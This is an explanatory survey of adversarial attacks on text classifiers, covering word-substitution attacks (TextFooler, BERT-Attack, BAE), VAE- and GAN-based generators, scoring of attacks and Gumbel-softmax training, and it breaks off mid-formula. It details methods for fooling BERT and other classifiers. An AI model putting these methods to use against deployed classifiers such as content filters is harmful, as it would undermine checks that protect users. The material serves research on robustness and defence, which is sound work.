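# Adversarial text attacks that combine BERT with a variational autoencoder

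## What are adversarial texts, masked language models and variational autoencoders?

An adversarial text is one that a machine-learning classifier labels wrongly but a human reader would label correctly. These classifiers sort texts into categories, such as film reviews into positive and negative or news stories into topics. In an example from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2020), a small neural network correctly labelled this sentence from a review as negative: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality". A program then changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully". The network labelled the new sentence positive, although a human reader would still see it as negative.

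That program kept the sentence and swapped words in it, which makes it a word-level substitution attack. A sentence-level attack rewrites the whole sentence, so its structure and length may also change. *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks* (Moraffah and Liu, 2024) gives the example of a restaurant review that begins "the absolute worst service I have ever had". The attack's version begins "the service here is, without a doubt, the worst" and continues the complaint for three more sentences, but the classifier labels it positive. Rewriting on this scale requires a text generator. Several attacks build theirs by combining BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks that turns a text into a vector and back.

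### What counts as an adversarial example

Write F for the victim classifier (the model under attack), x for the original text and x′ for the altered one. Jin and colleagues require two things of x′:

F(x′) ≠ F(x)  and  Sim(x′, x) ≥ s

Sim is a function that scores the similarity of two texts from 0 to 1, and s is the lowest score the attacker will accept. The attacker normally starts from texts that F classifies correctly, so a new label is wrong if the meaning has not changed. But Sim only estimates similarity. If an attack turns a complaint into faint praise and the pair still scores above s, x′ meets both conditions even though F has made no mistake. Jin and colleagues therefore also want x′ to read naturally and human readers to give it the same label as x.

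In *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) call an attack untargeted if the attacker will accept any wrong label and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one. They point out that the two are the same when there are only two classes.

An attack can also work without an original text. Ren, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models*, trained a generator that writes new film reviews of a chosen class. If the attacker chooses negative, a review is adversarial when people read it as negative but the victim model labels it positive. The similarity condition doesn't apply because there is no original text x to compare with, so the example's validity depends on how people read it.

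### Why text is harder than images

In the basic attack on an image classifier, the attacker computes the gradient g of the log-probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, with respect to the pixels, and shifts the pixels by r = −δ·g/‖g‖, where δ sets the size of the step. The result is still an image, and if δ is small enough, nobody can see the difference.

An attacker cannot take such a step with a sentence. The classifier's input is a series of one-hot vectors, lists as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at the position of the word and 0 everywhere else, and no two different vectors are a tiny distance apart. Classifiers do convert each word into an embedding, a list of a few hundred real numbers, and an attacker with access to the model can compute a gradient with respect to the embedding. But the shifted embedding "does not map to any word", as Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow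 (2016) write in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*. They proposed perturbing embeddings only as a way to train better classifiers, and no longer as a defence against attackers, who would have to send words.

Replacing the shifted vector with that of the nearest real word works rather badly. Ren and colleagues tried this with a standard image attack, the fast gradient sign method, on a network that classified film reviews. It succeeded on 25.7% of short reviews and 36.2% of long ones, compared with 85.1% and 90.5% for TextBugger, an earlier program that misspells words and swaps in synonyms. The nearest word may also be the wrong one. In the baseline embeddings that Miyato and colleagues examined, "bad" is among the ten closest neighbours of "good", since both adjectives are used with the same nouns.

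### What the attacker may know

In the white-box setting, the attacker has the victim model's weights and can compute gradients. In the black-box setting, the attacker can at most submit texts and see the output. Moraffah and Liu divide this setting further by the kind of feedback. A score-based attacker receives class probabilities, and a decision-based attacker receives only the label. A blind attacker receives nothing and can only write paraphrases without testing them on the model.

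Probabilities give an attacker much more information than labels do. Suppose a rewrite lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.98 to 0.70. A score-based attacker can see that the rewrite helped and build on it, while a decision-based attacker sees "negative" both times and learns almost nothing. In 2024, Moraffah and Liu considered score-based access the most common kind in practice, and cited Microsoft's Azure as an example of a commercial service that returned probabilities.

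Some attacks have features of both the white-box and black-box settings. Ren and colleagues' generator needs the victim model's gradients during training, but afterwards it produces adversarial texts without querying the model.

### Masked word prediction

BERT is a masked language model. It learns to predict hidden words in a sentence from the words on both sides, whereas an ordinary language model predicts each word only from the words to its left. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example "this movie is great", where "great" is the word to predict. The network gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap, and training lowers the loss, −ln p(great | the other words). The loss is 1.61 when the probability of "great" is 0.2, and 0.69 when it is 0.5.

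*What BERT is not* (2019), which applies tests from psycholinguistics to the model, lists the top five candidates that BERT's large version gives to complete some very short sentences. For "A robin is a …" they are bird, robin, person, hunter and pigeon. For "A hammer is a …" they are hammer, tool, weapon, nail and device. For "A hammer is an …" they are object, instrument, axe, implement and explosive, which all start with a vowel, so the model handles grammar very well. It handles meaning less well. For "A robin is not a …" the candidates are robin, bird, penguin, man and fly, and the first two make grammatical but false sentences.

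In an attack on a sentiment classifier, the main danger of taking replacement words from BERT is that it may suggest antonyms. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, give the example "the food was good", where BERT may well predict "bad" in place of "good", which fits the grammar and context but reverses the sentiment. *Conditional BERT Contextual Augmentation* (2018) gives a similar example, "this actor is good", where "bad" and "boring" are both possible predictions. BERT's training doesn't discourage these predictions because the loss is low for words that people are likely to write in the gap, and people often write "the food was bad". Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, state that BERT's masked model does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms. They also note a milder problem, which is that replacing "cat" with "dog" in "I like the cat" is just as fluent but changes the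 meaning. An attacker who takes candidates from BERT therefore needs another way to reject those that change the meaning.

BERT can be used both to carry out an attack and as the target of one. With a small output layer and further training on labelled texts, it becomes a classifier, and these experiments often use such classifiers as targets.

Masked prediction fills in the masked words and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. To change a sentence as a whole, an attacker needs a representation of the entire sentence, which the variational autoencoder provides.

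### The variational autoencoder

A plain autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns a text into a vector, and a decoder, which turns the vector back into the text. It can reconstruct the texts it was trained on, but points between their vectors mostly decode into nonsense. In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) encoded a sentence about buying groceries and the sentence "horses are my favorite animal", then decoded points on the line between the two vectors. The results included "horses are to buy any groceries" and "horses the favorite any animal".

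Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational version, which encodes each input as a region instead of a point. For a text x it works like this:

1. The encoder reads x and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each dimension of the vector. Together these define a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, q(z|x).
2. The program draws random noise ε from a standard Gaussian and computes the latent vector z = μ + σ·ε.
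3. The decoder writes a sentence from z, one word at a time. The probability of each word depends on z and on the words before it, and the product of these probabilities is p(x|z).
4. Training adjusts both networks so as to raise the objective below.

For example, if one dimension has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, a noise value of 0.6 gives z = 1.3, and a noise value of −1.2 gives z = 0.4. The decoder has to recover the same sentence from either value of z. Drawing the noise separately makes training practical because, for a given draw, z is an ordinary function of μ and σ, so gradients can pass back through the sampling step to the encoder.

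The objective has two terms:

L = E[ln p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is the reconstruction term, the log-probability that the decoder gives to the original text, averaged over draws of z. The second subtracts the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's Gaussian departs from the prior p(z), a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that is the same for every text. L is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, because it can never exceed ln p(x), the log-probability of the text under the whole model.

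For Gaussians the KL term has an exact formula, which Muñoz and Ramele (2026), in *KL Divergence Between Gaussians*, derive step by step. In one dimension it comes to

KL = ½(σ² + μ² − 1 − ln σ²)

With mean 1 and deviation 0.5, the KL divergence is ½(0.25 + 1 − 1 + 1.386), or about 0.82 nats (a nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). Of that, 0.5 comes from the mean being away from zero and 0.32 from the deviation being narrower than the prior's. The divergence is zero at mean 0 and deviation 1. If the mean stays at 1 while the deviation shrinks to 0.01, the divergence rises to 4.6 nats. With several dimensions, the divergences add up if the encoder treats the dimensions as independent, as it usually does.

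These numbers show how each term affects the space of latent vectors. Noise only makes reconstruction harder, so a model trained with the reconstruction term alone would shrink its deviations towards zero and become a plain autoencoder, with every text at an isolated point. The KL term penalises very small deviations and means far from the origin, so the regions widen and crowd together around the origin until nearly every point near the centre belongs to some text. Bowman and colleagues describe the codes as "soft ellipsoidal regions". The KL term alone would give every text the same mean and deviation, and z would carry no information. Something close to this happens in practice when the decoder learns to generate text without using z, a failure known as posterior collapse. Even a working model may store little information in the vector. In Bowman and colleagues' test on newspaper text,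 the reconstruction term was 99 nats and the KL term only 2, while a language model with no latent vector had a total loss of 100.

*Optimus* (2020), which describes a large text VAE with BERT as its encoder, shows how the KL term smooths the path between two sentences by comparing versions of the model with and without it. Both versions start at "the little girl plays with the toys" and move in ten equal steps to "there are children watching a train". With the KL term, the path runs through children playing with a toy car, playing in the playground, watching a play, watching a show and watching a circus, and ten of the eleven sentences differ from one another. Without it, there are only six different sentences, and the last four points all decode to the final one. This is a single pair of sentences, so it illustrates the claim more than it proves it. The version without the KL term still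 produces decent English here, unlike Bowman and colleagues' plain autoencoder of five years before. Its decoder is GPT-2, a language model already trained on a large body of text, which probably accounts for most of the grammar.

A VAE's latent space helps an attacker get around the problem that words are discrete. A slight change to a word's embedding gives a vector that matches no word, whereas the VAE's decoder can turn a slightly changed latent vector into a sentence. The change can also affect features that no single word controls. In *OptAGAN*, Tirotta and Lodi (2021) list length, tense, style and topic among the features that the latent vector of Optimus controls.

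Topic is on that list, however, which is a serious drawback. In the smooth version of the *Optimus* example, the little girl has already become "the child" and the toys have become a toy train one tenth of the way along the line. The objective rewards likely sentences and a well-filled space, but it has no term for keeping a text's facts or sentiment the same from one point to the next. An attack meant to produce a paraphrase has to add that constraint.

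### How researchers score an attack

The attack success rate is the percentage of correctly classified texts that the victim model misclassifies after the attack. If the victim classifies 90 of 100 texts correctly and the attack flips 45 of those, the success rate is 45/90, or 50%. The 10 texts it already misclassified are excluded. Some papers instead report after-attack accuracy, which is 45% in this example because the victim still classifies 45 of the 100 texts correctly.

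For texts written from scratch, the attack success rate is the share for which the victim model's label differs from the class the attacker requested. This rate can be well above zero even without an attack. When Ren and colleagues sampled from an ordinary VAE that had not been trained to deceive a classifier, the victim's label differed from the requested class for 10.3% of texts in the style of one review collection and 20.1% in the style of another. The examples they show from this VAE tend towards neutral sentiment.

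Most of these papers measure similarity by running both texts through a sentence encoder, usually Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, and taking the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. BERTScore, which Moraffah and Liu build into their attack, matches each word of the original with the most similar word of the rewrite and averages these similarities, giving more weight to rare words.

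Such scores can rank a worse attack above a better one. Garg and Ramakrishnan compared a version of their attack that only replaces words with one that also inserts them. Against a BERT classifier, the inserting version had higher sentence-encoder similarity on all four of their sentiment datasets. But people who read samples from three datasets identified the intended sentiment 1.4 to 5 percentage points less often in the inserting version and found its sentences less natural.

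Researchers use perplexity as a proxy for fluency. A language model gives each word of a text a probability based on the words before it, and perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability. If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity is 100. Lower values mean more predictable text. The value depends on which language model scores the text, and papers don't always use the same formula. For example, the values near 2.8 that Ren and colleagues report can't be compared with the values near 100 that Moraffah and Liu report. Ren and colleagues leave out the exponential. With it, and assuming natural logarithms, their 2.8 becomes about 16. They also scored their texts with a model they trained on film reviews, while Moraffah and Liu used GPT-2.

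Validity is the share of adversarial texts that human readers label as intended. A rewrite should keep the original's label, and a text generated from scratch should get the requested one. Jin and colleagues had two judges classify 100 film-review sentences and their altered versions, and the labels of the two versions agreed in 92% of cases. Samples of this size are typical but give fairly rough estimates. With 100 texts, a validity of 75% has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points. Garg and Ramakrishnan's annotators matched the official label on only 90% to 96% of the unaltered reviews, so a validity in the low nineties is about as high as can be expected.

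A success rate that counts invalid texts overstates how well an attack works. If readers give the original label to only 30 of the 45 flipped texts in the example above, the attack has produced 30 adversarial examples in 90 attempts, and its real rate is 33%. In the other 15, the attack has changed the text's meaning or made it unclear, so the victim's new label may well be right.

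## How do word-level substitution attacks work, and why do short texts limit them?

TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues released in 2019, changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" in a film review. Like TextFooler, most later word-level substitution attacks find the words that matter most to the victim classifier, list possible replacements, and swap them in one at a time until the label changes. BERT-Attack and BAE, both from 2020, follow the same steps but take their replacements from BERT.

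Researchers still use these attacks as standard tests. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) evaluates a defence against TextFooler and notes that TextAttack, a popular software library for such experiments, offers little support for methods newer than 2021. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, June 2026) uses BAE as a baseline for a new attack.

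### TextFooler

TextFooler needs the victim's class probabilities but not its weights. For a text x with correct label y, it works like this:

1. **Rank the words.** The program deletes each word in turn, submits the shortened text and records how far the probability of the correct label falls: I(w) = F_y(x) − F_y(x without w). If deleting "contrived" lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.95 to 0.60, the word scores 0.35. If a deletion changes the label, the program adds the rise in the new label's probability, which moves that word further up the list. It then drops stop words such as "the" and "when".
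2. **Collect synonyms.** For the top word, it takes up to 50 nearest neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. It uses counter-fitted embeddings, word vectors adjusted so that synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart.
3. **Filter them.** It keeps candidates with the same part of speech as the original word, and then only those that leave the whole sentence similar enough according to the Universal Sentence Encoder.
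4. **Replace.** It submits the text with each remaining candidate. If any of them changes the label, the program picks the one that keeps the text closest to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the probability of the correct label most, and goes on to the next word.

This is a greedy search, since the program takes the best option at each word and never goes back to revise it.

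Jin and colleagues attacked three classifiers on 1,000 test texts per dataset: a convolutional network, an LSTM (an older network that reads a text word by word) and a fine-tuned BERT. On MR, which contains single sentences from film reviews and averages 20 words per text, BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%. The attack changed 16.7% of the words and made 166 queries per text. On full reviews from the film site IMDB, which average 215 words, BERT's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6%, with 6.1% of the words changed and 1,134 queries per text. The LSTM's accuracy on IMDB fell from 89.8% to 0.3%. Human judges rated the grammar of the altered MR sentences 4.01 out of 5, compared with 4.22 for the originals.

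To see how much the ranking contributes, Jin and colleagues replaced randomly chosen words instead, keeping the share of changed words the same. BERT's accuracy on MR then fell only to 68.3%. But the ranking matters much less if the attack can continue through the whole text. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) tested such an attack, replacing words in random order with synonyms from the WordNet dictionary. Against BERT on MR, the random-order attack succeeded on 53.4% of sentences, and ranking by deletion succeeded on 54.0%. So on short texts, ranking probably helps mainly by reducing the number of changes the attack needs, which matters when changes are limited.

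### BERT-Attack and BAE

TextFooler collects the same synonyms for a word regardless of the sentence it appears in. Garg and Ramakrishnan give the example "The restaurant service was poor", where a synonym list may include "broke" for "poor". A masked language model uses the rest of the sentence, so it is more likely to suggest a word like "terrible".

BERT-Attack, by Li and colleagues, ranks words by masking them instead of deleting them. It then finds replacements by giving BERT the unmasked text and taking the most probable words at each position. Leaving the original word visible keeps the predictions closer to its meaning, and a single pass through BERT produces candidates for the whole text. For rare words, which BERT splits into pieces, the attack combines predictions for the pieces and ranks the combinations by perplexity. It discards candidates that are stop words or, in sentiment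 tasks, antonyms listed in a dictionary.

Li and colleagues compared the attack with TextFooler on BERT classifiers in 2020:

| Texts | Average words | Accuracy before | After TextFooler | After BERT-Attack | Words changed (TextFooler / BERT-Attack) | Queries (TextFooler / BERT-Attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, by topic | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 10.6% | 22.0% / 15.4% | 357 / 213 |
| Yelp reviews | 157 | 95.6% | 6.6% | 5.1% | 12.8% / 4.1% | 743 / 273 |
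| IMDB reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 6.1% / 4.4% | 1,134 / 454 |
| Real or fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 15.5% | 11.7% / 1.1% | 4,403 / 1,558 |

The accuracies are close, but BERT-Attack changed fewer words, especially in the longest texts. In the fake-news articles it changed about 10 words on average, while TextFooler changed about 100. In a negative IMDB review of a *Northanger Abbey* adaptation, changing just one word, "story" to "plot", made the classifier label it positive. Three human judges labelled 100 original and 100 altered IMDB reviews. Their majority label was correct for 91% of the originals and 85% of the altered ones, and the average grammar score fell from 3.9 to 3.7 out of 5.

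BAE masks the word before BERT predicts replacements, so the candidates may not resemble the original word at all. BAE then filters the top 50 by part of speech and sentence similarity. It can also insert a new word next to an existing one. For "This film offers many delights and surprises", the insertions included "lovely" before "film" and "pleasant" before "delights", and the classifier labelled the result negative even though it is more flattering than the original.

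Insertion made BAE's attack much stronger. On MR, BAE lowered BERT's accuracy from 85.3% to 44.1% when it could only replace words, to 32.1% when it could only insert them, to 20.3% when it could do either at each position, and to 19.2% when it could do both. TextFooler lowered it to 30.7% in the same experiment.

The replacement-only version was weaker than TextFooler against BERT on six of the seven datasets, but it was usually stronger against the LSTM and the convolutional network. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that it was weaker against BERT because the attacking BERT and the victim started from the same parameters, so the predicted words change the victim's internal representations very little. That can't be the whole explanation, because BERT-Attack also shares its starting parameters with the victim and still beat TextFooler in Li and colleagues' tests.

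People did prefer BAE's replacements to TextFooler's. They identified the intended sentiment in 84% to 85% of the texts from BAE's replacement-only version and in 79% to 83% of TextFooler's. On one dataset, they rated naturalness at 3.91 out of 5 for BAE's texts, 3.17 for TextFooler's and 4.26 for the originals. Garg and Ramakrishnan don't report the number of queries or the average share of words changed, so BAE is hard to compare with the other attacks on those measures. Their "IMDB", "Yelp" and "Amazon" datasets also have only 100 test items each, all single sentences, unlike the full reviews in the table.

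Results for the same attack differ widely between papers. Against a fine-tuned BERT on MR, TextFooler's success rate works out at 87% in Jin and colleagues' experiment and 64% in Garg and Ramakrishnan's. It was 74% in *BESA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2021). In the same paper, BERT-Attack had a lower success rate than TextFooler on both MR (63%, compared with 74%) and IMDB (85%, compared with 94%), the reverse of the order in the table.

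Filter strictness probably explains much of the variation. Yoo and colleagues ran an attack with TextFooler's ranking method and embeddings, but required both word similarity and BERTScore to be at least 0.9 because earlier work had found that high thresholds keep the meaning closer to the original. The attack succeeded on only 17.0% of MR sentences. Success rates for these attacks are therefore hard to interpret without the filter settings.

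### How substitutions go wrong

Filters catch only some of the replacements that reverse a text's meaning, such as "bad" for "good". An antonym dictionary covers only the pairs it lists, and sentence encoders can give high similarity scores to two sentences that differ in one decisive word. Smaller changes in meaning get through more easily. For example, BAE changed "Our server was great" to "Our server was decent", which is weaker praise, and BERT-Attack changed "highly recommend" to "inordinately recommend", which could sound like a complaint about the recommendation.

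Synonym lists can also produce bad substitutions. Jin and colleagues report "One man shows the ransom money" becoming "One man testify the ransom money", because "show" and "testify" are synonyms in only one sense of "show". TextFooler also changed "kid" to "girl", which adds information to the original. Without the sentence-similarity filter, it changed "melrose place" to "melrose mise"; with the filter, it produced "melrose spot". The second is better English, but both lose the reference to the television series *Melrose Place*. Removing the filter lowered BERT's accuracy on MR from 11.5% to 6.2%, so the filter blocks some successful attacks along with nonsensical substitutions.

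Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, selected candidates more strictly by using HowNet, a database that labels each sense of a word with basic units of meaning. They allowed a swap only between words that share the same labels in at least one sense. They argue that candidates from embeddings or language models inevitably include antonyms and words that are merely related.

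Another weakness of greedy attacks is that they choose each word almost independently. When the attack reaches the third word, it has already fixed the first two, and it keeps whichever candidate looks best at that point. Yang and colleagues found cases where changing the three top-ranked words together didn't fool the classifier but changing only the first and third did. A greedy attack can't find that pair because it works down the list and never undoes a change.

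BESA takes its candidate replacement words from BERT but searches by simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse change to escape a dead end. In the paper that introduced it, BESA fooled BERT on 97.9% of MR sentences and changed 11.0% of the words. BAE, which did better than TextFooler and BERT-Attack in the same test, succeeded on 83.2% and changed 14.4% of the words. BESA took about three times as long as BAE.

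Beam search, which keeps several partly altered texts at each step instead of one, also helps. Yoo and colleagues found that, with HowNet candidates, it raised success against BERT on MR from 53.6% to 81.2% and queries from 59 to 632. On the longer Yelp reviews, success rose only from 91.9% to 95.6%, while queries rose from 364 to 19,810. Beam search helped far more on short texts, where a greedy attack has fewer words left to make up for a bad choice.

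A better search may also succeed partly because it changes more words. Singh and colleagues' attack evolves a population of 60 altered texts by combining the changes from pairs of them. In its best result, it reduced a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, compared with 27.6% for BAE, but it changed nearly twice as many words as BAE did.

### The number of variants in short and long texts

Suppose a text has n words, each word has c candidate replacements, and the attack may change at most k words. The number of different altered texts is

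N = C(n,1)·c + C(n,2)·c² + … + C(n,k)·cᵏ

where C(n,j) is the number of ways to choose j words out of n. With 8 candidates per word and a limit of 10% of the words, this gives:

| Length of text | Changes allowed | Possible variants |
|---|---|---|
| 10 words (a headline) | 1 | 80 |
| 20 words (a sentence from a review) | 2 | 12,320 |
| 200 words (a full review) | 20 | about 1.9 × 10⁴⁵ |

The number of variants grows quickly with text length because a longer text has more places to change and allows more changes, each of which multiplies the possibilities. Going from 10 words to 20 multiplies the number of variants by 154.

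A limit of 10% is strict for a headline. It comes from *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021), which allowed changes to 10% of the words in long IMDB reviews but 30% in the much shorter AG News texts. Li, Xu and colleagues note that most attacks set no limit and sometimes change every word. At 30%, the 10-word headline has 64,400 variants. With no limit, Yoo and colleagues' formula (c + 1)ⁿ − 1 gives about 3.5 billion, though most would hardly be the same headline.

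All these figures are upper limits, because many words have no acceptable replacement. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, took up to eight neighbours for each word, discarded those that were too distant or made the text too improbable, and set no limit on the number of changes. IMDB reviews then had a median of 10³¹ variants and a maximum of 10²⁷¹. A 200-word review with eight replacements for every word would have about 10¹⁹¹ variants, while the median is equivalent to about 32 words with eight replacements each. A long review still has many variants after these losses, but a headline with replacements for only four of its words may have just 32.

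With so few variants, an attacker can try them all, and if none works, a better search won't help. With a limit of one change, TextFooler would stop before trying them all if any candidate for the top-ranked word lowered the probability of the correct label without changing the label. It would keep that candidate and have no changes left for the other nine words.

Several experiments support the idea that short texts are harder to attack. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through An Improved Beam Search Algorithm*, Zhao, Ge and colleagues (2021) attribute this to short texts having fewer content words and synonym combinations. PWWS, a greedy attack that uses dictionary synonyms, succeeded against BERT on 94.7% of IMDB reviews, which averaged 234 words in their data. It succeeded on 79.9% of the film-review sentences in SST-2, which averaged 17 words, and on 45.1% of SNLI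 examples, which averaged 8. SNLI involves a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, so length may not explain all of the last drop.

Without a limit on how many words it can change, an attack can flip short texts about as easily as long ones, but it has to rewrite a larger part of them. TextFooler's original tests had no such limit, and its success rate was 87% on the short MR sentences and 85% on the long IMDB reviews. It changed about 3.3 words in an average MR sentence of 20 words, where a 10% limit would allow 2. In an IMDB review, it changed about 13 of 215 words, well within the 21 that the same limit would allow. The similarity score was also lower for MR, at 0.65 compared with 0.86 for IMDB.

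In *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023) attacked RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, on SST-2 with a 10% limit. Its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 40.2% under TextFooler and to 70.3% under BERT-Attack, giving success rates of 57% and 25%. Yang and colleagues attacked the same type of model on SST-2 without that limit, and the success rates were higher, at 75% and 73%. Other settings also differed, so the limit may not explain the whole gap.

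Garg and Ramakrishnan tested different limits on the share of words BAE could change, using TREC, a set of questions that average fewer than eight words. The classifiers were fairly robust when the limit was 20% or lower, and the attack stopped improving at 40% to 50%. In a question that short, 10% is less than one word and 50% is only three or four.

Li and colleagues also expected BERT's replacement words to be less reasonable in very short texts, where there is little context to predict from, and suggested adding ordinary synonyms to the candidates. On the 8-word SNLI sentences, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy to 4.0%, while BERT-Attack reduced it to 7.4% but changed fewer words.

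Substitution keeps the original sentence frame, so even a large set of variants may have little variety. Any two of the headline's 80 variants share at least eight of their ten words, in the same positions. BAE's insertions make a sentence longer but leave the original words in order. None of these attacks can restructure a sentence as Moraffah and Liu's generator did with the restaurant review. PAEG, a 2023 attack built from BERT and a VAE, is supposed to have an advantage on short texts.

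## How did variational autoencoders first come to be used to attack classifiers?

Latent-vector attacks on text classifiers predate PAEG by several years, and the first ones did not use a VAE. In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) encoded a sentence as a vector, sampled 100 points close to it, decoded them and ran the decoded sentences through the victim classifier. If the victim's label stayed the same, the program widened the search slightly and sampled again. The victims were trained to classify whether a second sentence follows from a first (entailment), contradicts it or does neither. In one example, the first sentence was "The man wearing blue jean shorts is grilling" and the second, which contradicts it, was "The man is walking his dog". When the program changed the second sentence to "The man is walking by the dog", the simplest victim's label switched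 from contradiction to entailment.

The generator was an autoencoder combined with a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a discriminator network learns to tell real data from data produced by another network, which learns to fool it. Zhao, Dua and Singh mentioned VAEs as an option for later work. They assumed that a sentence decoded from a nearby vector keeps the original sentence's label, which becomes doubtful as the search moves outwards. When they attacked their most accurate classifier, the sentence about the dog became "A man is winning a race". In a pilot study with 20 sentence pairs, people judged 81% of the sentences that fooled a weaker classifier to be similar to the originals, but only 58% of those that fooled the most accurate one.

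*Generalizable Adversarial Attacks with Latent Variable Perturbation Modeling* (Bose, Cianflone and Hamilton, 2019) used a VAE's encoder and random latent vector, but its decoder produced a shift for each word of the original instead of writing new text. The program added each shift to the word's embedding and took the nearest real word, so the attack was still word-level substitution. The nearest-word step blocks gradients. When Bose and colleagues left that step out of training, the attack succeeded on 20% of unseen IMDB reviews. When they trained with a smooth approximation of it, the attack succeeded on 61%, changing at most 15% of the words. A version with a plain autoencoder reached 45%, so the random latent vector seems to have helped. The randomness also let the attacker try again with a new vector whenever an attempt failed.

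Also in 2019, *T3* used an autoencoder that encodes a sentence together with its grammatical tree, but it was not variational either.

### A generator that writes its own reviews

Ren and colleagues, who presented their attack at the ECAI conference in 2020, went further and had the decoder write the whole text. They wanted an attack that worked on a large scale. Rewriting existing reviews requires a supply of labeled reviews, each of which yields only a few adversarial texts, while a generator can keep writing new texts.

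Two earlier papers contain most of the elements of Ren and colleagues' method. Song, Kushman and Shu (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, made adversarial images from scratch by choosing a class and searching a GAN's latent space for images that a classifier mislabelled. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Controlled Generation of Text*, gave a text VAE a separate input for sentiment and trained it with a classifier that checked whether the output had the requested sentiment. Ren and colleagues cite neither paper, so they may have arrived at a similar design independently.

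Their generator is a conditional VAE, which means that the decoder receives a class label as well as a latent vector. Both encoder and decoder are gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that process a text one word at a time, much like an LSTM. During training, a review passes through them as follows:

1. The encoder reads the review and the program samples a latent vector z, as in any VAE.
2. The program looks up a learned vector c for the review's class, positive or negative, and combines it with z to form the decoder's starting state.
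3. The decoder writes a review x′, which goes to the victim classifier and to the discriminators.

The attacker can use the trained generator in two ways. To rewrite a given review, the program encodes it and decodes the result with the correct class label. To write a review from scratch, the program samples z from the standard Gaussian and the attacker picks a class.

A recurrent decoder is prone to posterior collapse because, in training, it receives the true preceding words at each step and can often predict the next word from them without z. Bowman and colleagues found that nearly all of their training runs ended with a KL term of zero unless they intervened. Ren and colleagues adopted two of Bowman's remedies. KL annealing starts with no penalty on the KL term and gradually raises its weight to 1, so the encoder can first learn to store information in z. Word dropout hides some of the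 preceding words from the decoder, which makes z more useful for prediction.

The victim was TextCNN, a convolutional network that Ren and colleagues chose because it was fast and common in industry. They trained it first and then froze its weights. If y_t is the wrong class that the attacker wants, the adversarial loss is

L_adv = −ln P(y_t | x′)

averaged over the generated texts. When the victim gives the wrong class a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.30, and at 0.9 it is 0.11. Lowering this loss requires a gradient that runs from the victim's output back to the decoder's weights, and the choice of words lies in between.

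### Gumbel-softmax

At each position, the decoder gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, and the program has to choose one. A slight change in the probabilities usually leaves the chosen word the same, but occasionally changes it. The victim's output therefore stays constant and then jumps, so there is no usable gradient for training.

Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, replaced the choice with a weighted mixture. If word i has probability pᵢ, its weight is

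wᵢ = exp((ln pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((ln pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

Here gᵢ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution, computed as −ln(−ln u) from a random number u between 0 and 1, and τ is a setting called the temperature. Picking the word with the largest value of ln p + g is equivalent to drawing a word at random according to the decoder's probabilities. The formula produces a softened version of that draw.

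Suppose the decoder gives "good" a probability of 0.5, "fine" 0.3 and "bad" 0.2, and the noise values are 0.2, 1.1 and −0.3. The sums of log probability and noise are −0.49, −0.10 and −1.91, so "fine" is drawn because its sum is highest. At a temperature of 1, the weights are 0.37 for "good", 0.54 for "fine" and 0.09 for "bad". At a temperature of 0.1, they are 0.02, 0.98 and almost zero. The program multiplies each word's embedding by its weight, adds the results and feeds the total to the victim classifier in place of a single word's embedding. The weights change smoothly with the probabilities, so the gradient can show, for example, that giving "good" slightly more weight would make the wrong label more likely.

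In a real attack, the decoder has to output words, so the victim never receives such mixtures. A low temperature narrows this gap, but Jang and colleagues note that it also makes the gradients noisier. They start at a high temperature and gradually lower it to a small value above zero. Their formula is the better one for implementing Ren and colleagues' attack, because the version in the later paper takes the logarithm of the decoder's raw score plus the noise, which is undefined whenever that sum is negative. The later version is probably a misprint.

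### Keeping the text true to its label

The adversarial loss alone doesn't require a text to be adversarial. If the attacker requests a positive review and wants the victim to label it negative, the generator can lower the loss by writing a negative review. Ren and colleagues therefore added one discriminator for each class. The discriminator for class k outputs D_k(x), the probability that x is a real review of that class, and its objective is

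L_disc,k = E[ln D_k(x)] + E[ln(1 − D_k(x′))]

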